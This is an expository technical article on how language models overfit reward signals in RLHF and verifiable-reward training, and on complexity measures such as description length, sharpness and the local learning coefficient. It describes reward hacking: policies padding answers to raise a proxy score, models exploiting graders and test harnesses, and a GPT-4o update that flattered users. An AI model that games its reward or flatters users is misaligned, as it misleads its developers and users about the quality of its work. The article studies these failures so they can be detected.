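# Complexity Measures for Language Models and Overfitting to Reward Signals

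## What does it mean for a language model to overfit a reward?

A large language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next word in a text. Developers then train it further to make its answers useful to people, and much of this later training uses rewards. The model writes a response, a scorer gives it a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behavior) to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score stands in for something that is hard to measure, such as whether a summary is good. Models sometimes learn to raise the score without improving what it is meant to measure, and people in the field often call this overfitting.

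The term "overfitting" comes from statistics, where it means, more narrowly, that a model fits the quirks of its training examples and does worse on new ones. Statisticians have long tried to predict overfitting from complexity measures, which are numbers computed from the trained model that express how complicated a function it has learned. Two examples are the length of the model's shortest description and how fast its performance drops when its weights are changed slightly. Whether any of these measures is informative about a model trained on rewards depends on the kind of failure, since at least four quite different ones are called overfitting.

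### From preferences to a policy

ROUGE, the usual automatic score for summaries, counts the words a summary shares with one that a person wrote, which is only a rough guide to quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) replaced it with human judgment to train a model that summarizes forum posts. This approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard method. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides it into three steps. Developers train a model that can follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the original model against the reward model.

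The preferences come in pairs. An annotator sees one post and two summaries of it and picks the better, because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, point out, people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. To turn picks into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and makes the chance of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference in scores:

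$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ is the rejected one. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 percent chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88 percent chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them.

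The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen summary two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. According to Lambert, developers usually train on each pair only once to avoid overfitting.

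Now the summarizer trains against these scores. Reinforcement learning has its own name for the model in training, the policy, meaning a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts probability toward whatever scored well. The score is the proxy reward; the quality it is supposed to track is the true reward. Left alone, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model, so the objective subtracts a penalty for distance:

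$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one.

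For example, suppose the summarizer can write only a short summary or a long one, and training raises the probability of the long one from 50 to 90 percent. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. It would be zero if training had changed nothing. If long summaries had started at 1 percent and risen to only 50 percent, the divergence would be about 1.61, because it is large when the new policy often produces something the old one almost never did.

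The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so a smaller $\beta$ shifts the policy further toward high-reward responses. In the same toy case, if long summaries score one point more than short ones and the two started out equally likely, the best policy produces 73 percent long summaries at $\beta = 1$ and 98 percent at $\beta = 0.25$.

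Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that compares a final answer with the known solution to a math problem, or runs code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. Developers often keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time, because a problem it always or never solves provides no learning signal. They may train on the same problems hundreds of times. Many also remove the KL penalty because they consider a checker harder to exploit than a learned score. Models can still exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task, as Lambert describes in the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*.

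Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the preference pairs but needs no separate reward model. It turns the formula for the best policy around. If the best policy multiplies original probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, then any policy implies a reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a constant that cancels within a pair. Putting that implied reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

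and developers can minimize it like any ordinary training loss, without sampling new responses. The policy has become its own reward model, and it can still over-optimize.

### Four failures under one name

Suppose the annotators preferred longer summaries, perhaps because length looks like thoroughness. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes the well-known length bias of reward models to this preference.

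First, the reward model may misjudge new pairs, which is called reward-model error here. For example, it may score a padded summary of an unfamiliar post above a crisp one when people prefer the crisp one. The reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* showed a mild form of this error. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the edited version 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for human judges. Accuracy on new pairs can be low in general. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured 61.5 percent on a set of long answers to open questions, 70 percent on technical answers and 80 percent on synthetic dialogues, where guessing would get 50. Part of the shortfall is noise in the labels, which no model could predict. Still, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats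 generalization to unseen prompts, responses and policies as the central obstacle in reward modeling.

Over-optimization happens when a policy trains against such a score for too long. Our summarizer learns to add sentences because they raise its score. At first the added sentences carry information that readers want, and both the proxy reward and the true reward rise. Once there is nothing useful left to add, the summarizer pads, and the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

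Reward can rise during training almost entirely because answers get longer. When Singhal and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the open questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When they compared only answers of similar length, 2 percent of the reward gain remained. They then replaced the learned reward with one based only on hitting a target length. Against the model before reinforcement learning, the policy rewarded for length won 56 percent of comparisons, and the normally trained policy won 58 percent. The judges were language models standing in for people, and they may also favor longer answers, so these win rates need some caution. The result is not over-optimization in the full sense, because the judges still preferred the trained model to the original.

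How much a reward model's errors contribute to over-optimization depends on where they occur. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) studied artificial proxies that were wrong in chosen places, for example by reversing the ranking of only the best responses or only the worst. Errors near the top caused most of the harm. A proxy that ranked only the best tenth of responses correctly and misgraded the rest came close to the ideal win rate at moderate KL divergence. This makes sense because optimization soon moves the policy toward high-scoring responses. A reward model can therefore have good average accuracy on held-out pairs, the figure developers most often report, and still misrank the best responses, where errors matter most.

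Next is prompt overfitting, the closest of the four to overfitting in the statistical sense. The policy does well on its training prompts and badly on new prompts of the same kind. Suppose the summarizer has trained on the same 500 posts many times. It has learned which extra details raise the score on those posts, and on a new post it adds details that don't fit, so even the reward model, which favors length, gives it a lower score. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, formalize this as the generalization gap, which is the difference between the average reward over the training prompts and the expected reward over the distribution those prompts came from, using the same reward function for both.

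Such gaps do appear with program-checked rewards. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model learned to write code in Dafny, a language whose tools check proofs that a program meets its specification, and reward on held-out problems fell behind reward on the training problems. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes a subtler case. Standard training earned much more training reward than a variant that repeatedly reduced the weight update to its single strongest component, yet the two scored almost the same on the test set. Test accuracy alone would not have revealed this overfitting, since it never dropped.

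The last failure is unwanted spread, in which a behavior learned in one domain also appears in others. For example, the summarizer, used as a general assistant, now answers a yes-or-no question with three paragraphs. Spread can also be useful, and developers rely on it. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training on mathematics with a checker raised scores on a programming test by 24.4 points, though the training prompts contained almost no programming. Training on chat with a reward model raised them by 23.8. In the same experiments, models trained with the reward model wrote longer chat responses as their training prompts became more open-ended. Whatever transfers skill between domains can presumably also transfer a tendency to write long responses, or a more harmful behavior. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) links over-optimization to emergent misalignment,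 the broadly harmful behavior that can follow fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain.

### Why more prompts cure one failure and not another

Ordinary overfitting comes from having too little data. The summarizer can raise its reward by exploiting chance features of 500 training posts, but these average out over five million. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on this kind of error. For an update of a given size in bits, the error term in the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training prompts, so using four times as many prompts halves it.

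Nothing similar protects against over-optimization. In the earlier toy example with $\beta = 0.25$, if the reward model gives long summaries an extra point on every possible post, the best policy writes long summaries 98 percent of the time, regardless of the number of posts. The policy earns the same proxy reward on new posts as it did in training, so its generalization gap is zero even though its summaries are bad.

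*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the reward looks trustworthy before optimization. A model can give three outputs to a prompt. Two have probability 0.49 each, and people would accept them at rates of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has probability 0.02 and an acceptance rate of 0.4, but it triggers a spurious part of the reward and gets the highest score. Of the two common outputs, the more acceptable one gets the higher reward, so a spot check would suggest that the reward is reliable. Optimization then shifts probability to the third output. The example has no sampling error, since every probability is known.

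Lambert makes the same distinction between overfitting and over-optimization. In overfitting, the training score and the held-out score measure the same task on different data. In over-optimization, the policy does get better at what the score measures, but the score was never quite right. Lambert's lecture calls this a measurement problem, not a generalization problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) instead describes it as distribution shift. The optimized policy produces responses unlike any in the preference data, and the reward model's scores for them are unreliable. This sounds like a failure of the reward model to generalize.

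Both descriptions are correct because they concern different models. The policy generalizes well. The reward model may not. If it doesn't, more preference pairs can help, provided they include the kind of padded text the trained policy now writes and annotators rate that text lower. If the annotators favor padding, more of their judgments will only teach the reward model to match that preference more closely. Training the policy on more prompts doesn't help in either case.

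### The case for an early warning

Testing for these failures directly requires fresh human judgments, new problems, or a search through unchecked domains, and it can still miss them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. Lambert's lecture recounts that the training included a reward built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on benchmarks, and trial users preferred it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but no evaluation before release measured flattery.

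Training reward is easy to track, but it is a poor guide to benchmark accuracy. *CircuitLens* (2026) compared ways of choosing problems for RLVR and found a correlation of −0.18 between a run's training reward and its later accuracy on benchmarks. The selection that ended with the lowest reward scored highest on a standard set of grade-school math problems. This is partly expected, because a run on harder problems earns less reward whatever it learns, but it means the reward curve is of little use as a warning of overfitting.

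A complexity measure would be another number that is easy to compute from the trained model and needs no new labels. It might reveal some of the four failures before a more laborious evaluation does. It seems most likely to work for prompt overfitting, because statistical theory relates complexity to the gap between performance on training data and on new data. It looks much less promising for over-optimization. A policy that has learned to write more, whatever the prompt, has learned something very simple, and a complexity measure may well not detect a problem.

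## How can the complexity of what a model has learned be measured?

A model with billions of weights may have learned a rule as simple as "write more", so its size doesn't measure the complexity of what it has learned. Most measures of that complexity count bits or test how far the weights can move before the model gets worse. A few use only the model's outputs or its internal activity. These measures can give conflicting results for the same model, partly because some of them change when the weights change but the behavior doesn't.

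### Why the number of weights is a poor guide

Classical learning theory measures the complexity of a class of models, meaning everything that one architecture could learn, rather than the complexity of the particular model that training produces. One such measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules "a summary is good if it has more than $t$ words" has a VC dimension of 1. A single summary can be labeled good or bad by changing $t$, but no $t$ labels the shorter of two summaries good and the longer one bad. If the training examples far outnumber the VC dimension, the theory guarantees that every rule in the class does about as well on new examples as on the training examples.

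Rademacher complexity replaces the labels with coin flips $s_i$, each $+1$ or $-1$, and measures how well the best member of the class can fit them:

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\, h(x_i)\right]$$

This measure is close to 0 for the length rules when there are many summaries, and it is 1 for a class that can fit any labels. The usual guarantee bounds the error on new data by roughly the training error plus this number.

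In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave a random label to each of the 50,000 training photos in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and trained standard image networks on them in the usual way. A network with 1.65 million weights reached 100 percent accuracy on the random labels but 9.8 percent on test photos, where guessing gets 10 percent. With the true labels and the same settings, it reached 100 percent in training and 86 percent on the test. Because the network can fit random labels, the Rademacher complexity of the class of functions it can represent must be close to 1, so the guarantee permits an error rate of 100 percent. VC dimension fails for much the same reason. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels for $n$ examples with $d$ input numbers each. For CIFAR-10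 that is about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth of what their network had.

The two networks have the same architecture, so any measure that depends only on architecture gives them the same value, even though one learned to recognize objects and the other learned nothing useful. Large networks can still generalize well, but, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, bounds derived from the architecture are usually too weak to explain when they do.

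Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that none of this is special to neural networks. A polynomial of degree 15 can pass through almost any small set of points. But if training penalizes the higher powers more heavily, the same polynomial fits a straight line when the points lie on one. In Wilson's tests, the penalized polynomial did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial of degree 15, regardless of the amount of data. The penalty didn't change the number of coefficients, so the difference came from which of the many possible fits the training preferred.

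Zhang and colleagues later proposed that any measure of generalization must at least give different values for a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels. Wilson endorses this requirement.

### Counting bits

Description length can meet that requirement. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives a general definition, in which a complexity measure assigns every possible predictor $f$ a length $\ell(f)$ in bits, under one condition:

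$$\sum_f 2^{-\ell(f)} \le 1$$

The condition limits how many predictors can have short descriptions. At most $2^k$ predictors can have descriptions of $k$ bits or less, so at most 1,024 fit within 10 bits. Because there are so few, one that fits the data is unlikely to do so by chance. A predictor that guesses at random gets 50 yes-or-no labels right with probability $2^{-50}$, so the chance that any of 1,024 such predictors does it is at most $2^{-40}$. But up to $2^{60}$ predictors can have descriptions of 60 bits or less, and among that many, one could easily get all 50 labels right by guessing.

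A description length $\ell(f)$ also defines a prior, the probability assigned to each predictor $f$ before seeing any data. Setting $P(f) = 2^{-\ell(f)}$ halves the probability with each extra bit. If $\ell(f)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $f$, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, the result is the Solomonoff prior. No algorithm can compute that length in general, but any actual compression method gives an upper bound on it, which is enough for a guarantee.

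Wilson states the guarantee as follows. Let $R(h)$ be the expected error of a trained model $h$ on new data, $\hat{R}(h)$ its error on $n$ training examples, and $\Delta$ the range of possible errors. Except with a small probability $\delta$, which one can choose, the gap between the two errors stays within this limit:

$$R(h) - \hat{R}(h) \le \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta) + \log(1/P(h))}{2n}}$$

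The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which, for one predictor fixed in advance, limits the chance that the training error falls below the true error by $t$ or more to $e^{-2nt^2/\Delta^2}$. Assigning each predictor a share $\delta P(h)$ of the permitted failure probability and solving for $t$ gives the square root in the bound. The shares add up to at most $\delta$, so the guarantee covers all predictors at once, including whichever one training picks. The prior must be fixed before training because a prior chosen afterwards could give the largest share to the predictor that training picked.

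To compute the bound, one trains a model by any method, measures its training error, compresses the model file and puts the compressed size into the formula. Suppose the network for CIFAR-10 compressed to 8,000 bits. At 95 percent confidence, its error on new photos would be at most 24 percentage points above its training error. If all 1.65 million weights were stored as 32-bit numbers instead, the file would have 53 million bits and the maximum gap would grow to about 1,900 points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because error can never exceed 100 percent anyway.

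PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") need fewer bits because they don't require exact weights. They replace $\log 1/P(h)$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, where $Q$ is a distribution over weights that work well. For example, suppose a weight can lie between −1 and 1, and every value from 0.3 to 0.4 works equally well. Specifying that interval takes $\log_2(2/0.1)$, or 4.3 bits, while specifying the weight to four decimal places takes 14.3 bits. A model whose weights can vary without hurting performance takes fewer bits to describe, which is the main theoretical reason to expect flat solutions to generalize. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that limits the error of a CIFAR-10 classifier with millions of weights to 16.6 percent.

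For a fine-tuned model, the natural prior centers on the weights before fine-tuning, so only the update takes bits to describe. The guarantee still covers only the generalization gap, so it does not protect against a faulty score.

Language models need two adjustments, because the tokens in a text aren't independent and the usual loss has no upper limit. Whole documents could serve as the independent examples, but a modern language model has hundreds of times more weights than training documents. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) notes that this approach would require compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely degrades it. The paper instead bounds a narrower quantity, the loss when the next token is redrawn and the preceding text stays the same, and limits the worst-case loss by mixing a little uniform guessing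 into the predictions. In an illustrative calculation with 3 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight, this loss is guaranteed to exceed the training loss of around 2 nats per token by no more than about 1.8 (a nat is 1.44 bits). Uniform guessing has a loss of about 11, so the bound is informative, though still loose.

The main weakness of description length is that it depends on the code. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, asked how many bits it takes to send the CIFAR-10 labels to someone who already has the photos. Without any model the answer is 166,000. Sending a trained network first and then the labels it gets wrong sounds better, but even a network that specialists had compressed for storage took more than 14 million bits. A variational code did much better. It sends a spread of weights and has the same KL term as the PAC-Bayes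 bound:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \mathbb{E}_{w \sim Q}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_w(y_i \mid x_i)\Big]$$

In practice, $Q$ is a bell curve around each weight, and gradient descent tunes the centers and widths. This brought the total down to 89,000 bits. On handwritten digits with random labels, the same method stored almost no information in the weights and left the labels at their full length. This is the right result, because no code can shorten random labels by more than a few bits except by rare luck.

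But the networks with the shortest variational codes were also poor classifiers, with test accuracy below 70 percent on CIFAR-10. The prior may be one cause. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) objects that variational codes require a seemingly arbitrary choice of prior, and proves that codes without this defect exist for Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Blier and Ollivier doubt that the prior was the problem in their experiments, because several priors gave similar results. They think it more likely that independent bell curves describe too crudely which weights work.

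### Predicting before training

The best code in the same experiments never describes the weights at all. It needed 45,300 bits for the CIFAR-10 labels, half the variational figure, and the final network had a test accuracy of 93 percent. In prequential coding, the model predicts each example before training on it, and the costs of all these predictions add up:

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

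Here $p_{i-1}$ is the model after training on the first $i-1$ examples. A receiver who decodes the labels one by one can repeat the same training with the same random seed, and so obtains the final model without being sent it. The information in that model is the total code length minus the code length of the same labels under the final model. On a graph of the loss against the number of examples, this difference is the area between the curve and its final level.

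Suppose a model starts untrained and learns as it encodes 400 yes-or-no labels. The first 100 labels take 1 bit each, the next 100 take 0.6 bits each, and the last 200 take 0.3 bits each, for a total of 220 bits. If the final model takes 0.2 bits per label, it would encode all 400 in 80 bits. The model's description length is the difference, 140 bits.

Prequential coding suits reward models well because their training loss is already a code length. A preference pair takes 0.18 bits to encode if the reward model ranks it correctly by two points, 3.07 bits if it ranks it wrongly by two points, and 1 bit if it scores both responses equally. The method suits policies less well because it requires a fixed list of outcomes to predict, and in reinforcement learning the policy generates its own data.

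Retraining after every example would take far too long, so researchers retrain at a few points and use each model to predict the whole next block of examples. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, let the blocks grow exponentially, since the loss changes fastest at the start. Language models in pretraining usually read each text once, so every batch is new when the model predicts it, and the code length can be calculated from the ordinary training curve without retraining. Finzi and colleagues applied this to Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. The estimated information in a model grew roughly with the square root of its size, so a model with four times the weights held about twice the information. At these sizes the estimate was still larger than the space needed to store each weight in 4 bits,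 but Finzi and colleagues expect it to become smaller somewhere between 20 and 30 billion weights.

On this definition, a model is simple if a given learner can learn it from few examples, so its measured complexity depends heavily on the learner. Marty and colleagues point out that pretraining puts information into the weights before the measurement starts, which gives some complicated functions a short description length. A language model that can already write long summaries would presumably need very few examples to learn to write them every time, so padding would have a very short description length.

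The rule with the shorter description can also be the wrong one. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.3 extra bits to encode each label, while the correct rule takes 1,000 bits and needs no extra bits. The shortcut gives the shorter total until there are 3,000 labels. Marty and colleagues tested this trade-off on images of handwritten digits in which either the color or a watermark partly revealed the answer. They estimated each rule's length by prequential coding, predicted how much data a network would need before it switched from one rule to the other, and trained networks to check. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This is good evidence that the estimated bits correspond to something real in training, at least for small networks and features that are easy to separate.

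Prequential codes also have a known flaw called the catch-up problem. A large network may overfit the first few examples and predict the next ones worse than guessing would. One of Blier and Ollivier's networks beat guessing on new labels after 1,000 photos, but needed 5,000 to make up for its poor early predictions. Switching between models during the encoding reduces the problem.

### How sharply the loss rises

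The toy weight that worked anywhere between 0.3 and 0.4 was cheap to describe because the loss was flat around it. Sharpness measures this directly. The most common version disturbs the weights $w$ by a vector $v$ of length at most $\rho$ and records the worst increase in the loss $L$:

$$S_\rho(w) = \max_{\|v\| \le \rho} L(w+v) - L(w)$$

Nobody can search every direction in a space of billions of weights, so researchers approximate sharpness by taking one step of length $\rho$ along the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and measuring the loss there. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so they use the curvature instead. For small $\rho$, the sharpness is about $\rho^2/2$ times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Researchers can find that eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian, which doesn't require writing out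 the matrix.

Other versions average over random disturbances, and the choice can change the result completely. Take a model with a million weights whose loss has a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and none in the others. The worst disturbance raises the loss by $500\rho^2$ and the average one by $0.0005\rho^2$. Effective dimensionality is a compromise that counts the sharp directions. Wilson defines it as

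$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{h_i}{h_i + \alpha}$$

where the $h_i$ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian and $\alpha$ sets what counts as sharp. With $\alpha = 1$ and eigenvalues of 100, 10, 0.01 and 0.01, it is about 1.9. Two of the four directions matter, and the data have barely constrained the others.

The gradient norm, $\|\nabla L(w)\|$, takes less compute than any of these measures because training computes gradients anyway. It measures the slope at the current weights, which is a first approximation to sharpness when training hasn't reached a minimum. At an exact minimum it is zero, no matter how steep the sides are. Gradients from small batches also contain sampling noise, which inflates the norm.

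All of these numbers face an objection that Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, trace to a 2017 paper by Dinh and colleagues. Many networks use a unit called ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. One can divide all the weights and biases that lead into a layer of such units by a positive number $\alpha$, multiply the weights that lead out of it by $\alpha$, and the network computes exactly the same function:

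$$W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x + b_1) + b_2 = \alpha W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\tfrac{1}{\alpha}W_1x + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}b_1\right) + b_2$$

The sharpness, however, changes. For example, a network with two weights, $a$ leading in and $b$ leading out, has loss $(ab-1)^2$ if it should output 1 when the input is 1. The settings $a=1, b=1$ and $a=0.1, b=10$ both have zero loss and give the same output for every input. Adding 0.01 to $a$ raises the loss to 0.0001 in the first case and to 0.01 in the second, a hundred times as much. More extreme values with the same product can make the network arbitrarily sharp.

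Language models allow the same rescaling even where they don't use ReLU. In standard attention, which a Transformer uses to relate words to each other, the model multiplies "query" numbers by "key" numbers, so doubling the query weights and halving the key weights doesn't change the result. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by adding the product of two small matrices to the fixed original weights, so scaling one matrix up and the other down by the same factor doesn't change the result either.

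Wilson accepts the objection but doesn't think it refutes the link between flatness and generalization. Gradient descent and standard penalties on large weights both depend on how the weights are scaled, so training may never produce the extreme rescalings that break the link. Flat solutions also compress better. This defense is fair for comparing models that share an architecture and a training recipe, but much weaker when the recipes differ, because a different recipe may also have changed how the weights are scaled.

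### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) avoids the problem by measuring how quickly the low-loss region shrinks as the loss tolerance tightens, rather than its size. For a single weight $w$ whose best value is 0, a loss of $w^2$ stays below 0.0001 between −0.01 and 0.01, a region 0.02 wide. A loss of $w^4$ stays below 0.0001 between −0.1 and 0.1, a region 0.2 wide. If the tolerance becomes 10,000 times smaller, the first region becomes 100 times narrower and the second only 10 times narrower. The widths are proportional to the tolerance raised to the powers 1/2 and 1/4, respectively, and these exponents are the LLCs.

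In general, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weights near a minimum $w^*$ whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, build on a theorem by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, which gives the form of this volume for small $\epsilon$:

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant, and $m$ is a whole number that is 1 in simple cases. Halving a small tolerance then requires $\lambda$ more bits of precision in the weights. When the loss grows quadratically in all $d$ directions, $\lambda$ is $d/2$, which is half the number of weights. Neural networks have many directions in which the loss is flatter than that or doesn't change at all, so their LLC can be much lower. Curvature can't distinguish among these flatter directions. For example,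 $w^4$ and $w^6$ both have a second derivative of zero at 0, but their LLCs are 1/4 and 1/6.

The two-weight network shows why rescaling does no harm. The weights with zero loss form the curve $ab=1$, and those with a loss below 0.0001 form a band around it. The band is about 0.014 wide near $a=1, b=1$ and 0.002 wide near $a=0.1, b=10$. If the loss tolerance falls a hundredfold, the band becomes ten times narrower at both points. The exponent is therefore 1/2 at both, and rescaling changes only the constant.

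The LLC also affects the Bayesian posterior, which is the distribution over weights that results from combining a prior with the data. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) compares two solutions by their values of roughly $nL + \lambda \log n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, $L$ is the loss per example and $\lambda$ is the LLC. The solution with the lower value has the higher posterior probability. If the losses are equal, this is the solution with the lower LLC. A simpler solution can also be more probable even if it fits the data slightly worse. With 10,000 examples, an LLC that is lower by 20 makes up for a loss that is higher by as much as 0.018 per example, but with a million examples it makes up for less than 0.0003.

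Wang and Murfet used this to influence what small Transformers learned when trained to decide whether a string of brackets was properly nested. On the training data, a rule that only compared the number of opening and closing brackets did as well as the correct rule, although it would wrongly accept a closing bracket followed by an opening one. By giving some training strings more weight, they changed the LLCs of the two solutions, and with them the share of trained models that used each rule. The reasoning assumes that ordinary training tends to find the solutions that the posterior favors. This is still a hypothesis, but the result supports it.

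Nobody can measure $V(\epsilon)$ for a large network directly. The estimate comes from wandering around the trained weights and recording how much worse the loss gets on average:

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L_n(w)\big] - L_n(w^*)\Big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

Here $L_n$ is the training loss, and the average runs over weights drawn with probability proportional to $\exp\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\}$. The second term keeps the samples close to $w^*$. To draw them, Lau and colleagues start at the trained weights and repeat a step much like ordinary training, known as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics:

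$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big) + \text{noise}$$

Each step computes the gradient on a small batch $B$, uses it to move the weights toward lower loss, pulls them back toward $w^*$ and adds random noise with variance $\eta$. After a warm-up period, the method averages the losses from the remaining steps. Each sample takes about as much compute as one training step.

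The formula gives the right answers for the single weight. Without the pull, samples under the loss $w^2$ have an average loss of $1/(2n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2. Under $w^4$ the average is $1/(4n\beta)$, which gives 1/4. But a pull of $\gamma = 2n\beta$ halves the estimate for $w^2$ to 1/4, the correct value for $w^4$. If the pull is too weak, the samples can drift to another solution. If training stopped short of a minimum, the samples may have a lower average loss than the starting weights, which makes the estimate negative.

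Nobody knows how accurate LLC estimates are for real language models. Furman and Lau found that the estimates agreed well with exact values in deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights. These networks have many layers but no nonlinear units such as ReLU, and exact values aren't available for networks that have such units. Furman and Lau also rescaled two layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. This rescaling doesn't change the LLC itself, but it may change the estimate if the step sizes are poorly chosen. The estimate stayed the same, but they had to adjust each layer's step size by hand, using the known scaling factor. Outside an experiment that factor is unknown, so the sampler has to adapt its step sizes as it runs.

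Relative LLC values may still be useful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, reports that the LLC can distinguish models trained under different settings even when their training losses are similar. The LLC is also harder to apply to policies, because the theory assumes that the loss is the average negative log-probability of the training data. A reward doesn't have this form, so anyone who computes the LLC of a policy must first choose a loss.

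### Local volume

Local volume includes the constant $c$ that the LLC omits. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the probability that randomly initialized weights land in the region around the trained model where its behavior stays nearly the same. "Nearly the same" usually means an average KL divergence below 0.01 nats between the two models' outputs. This measure needs no labels or loss, and the trained weights don't have to be at a minimum, so it suits policies better than the LLC does. The negative logarithm of the probability is a description length.

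To estimate the volume, they pick a random direction, search for the distance $r$ at which the behavior has changed too much, and repeat this for about a hundred directions. For a model with $N$ weights, the volume is proportional to the average of $r^N$. For Pythia 31M, a very small language model, the resulting probability is about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, which corresponds to 1.2 billion bits. This is too high for a description length, because storing the model's 31 million weights as 32-bit numbers would take only about 1 billion bits.

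This is partly because the method almost always underestimates the volume. The region is long in a few directions and thin in most, so a random direction nearly always hits a thin side. Because the formula raises $r$ to the power of 31 million, a direction in which the region extends just one percent further counts for $10^{134{,}000}$ times as much. The average therefore practically equals its largest term, and the sample never includes the directions that contribute most. Scherlis and Belrose use statistics that the Adam optimizer collects during training to steer the sample toward flatter directions. This raises the estimates considerably, but nobody knows how far they still are from the true volume.

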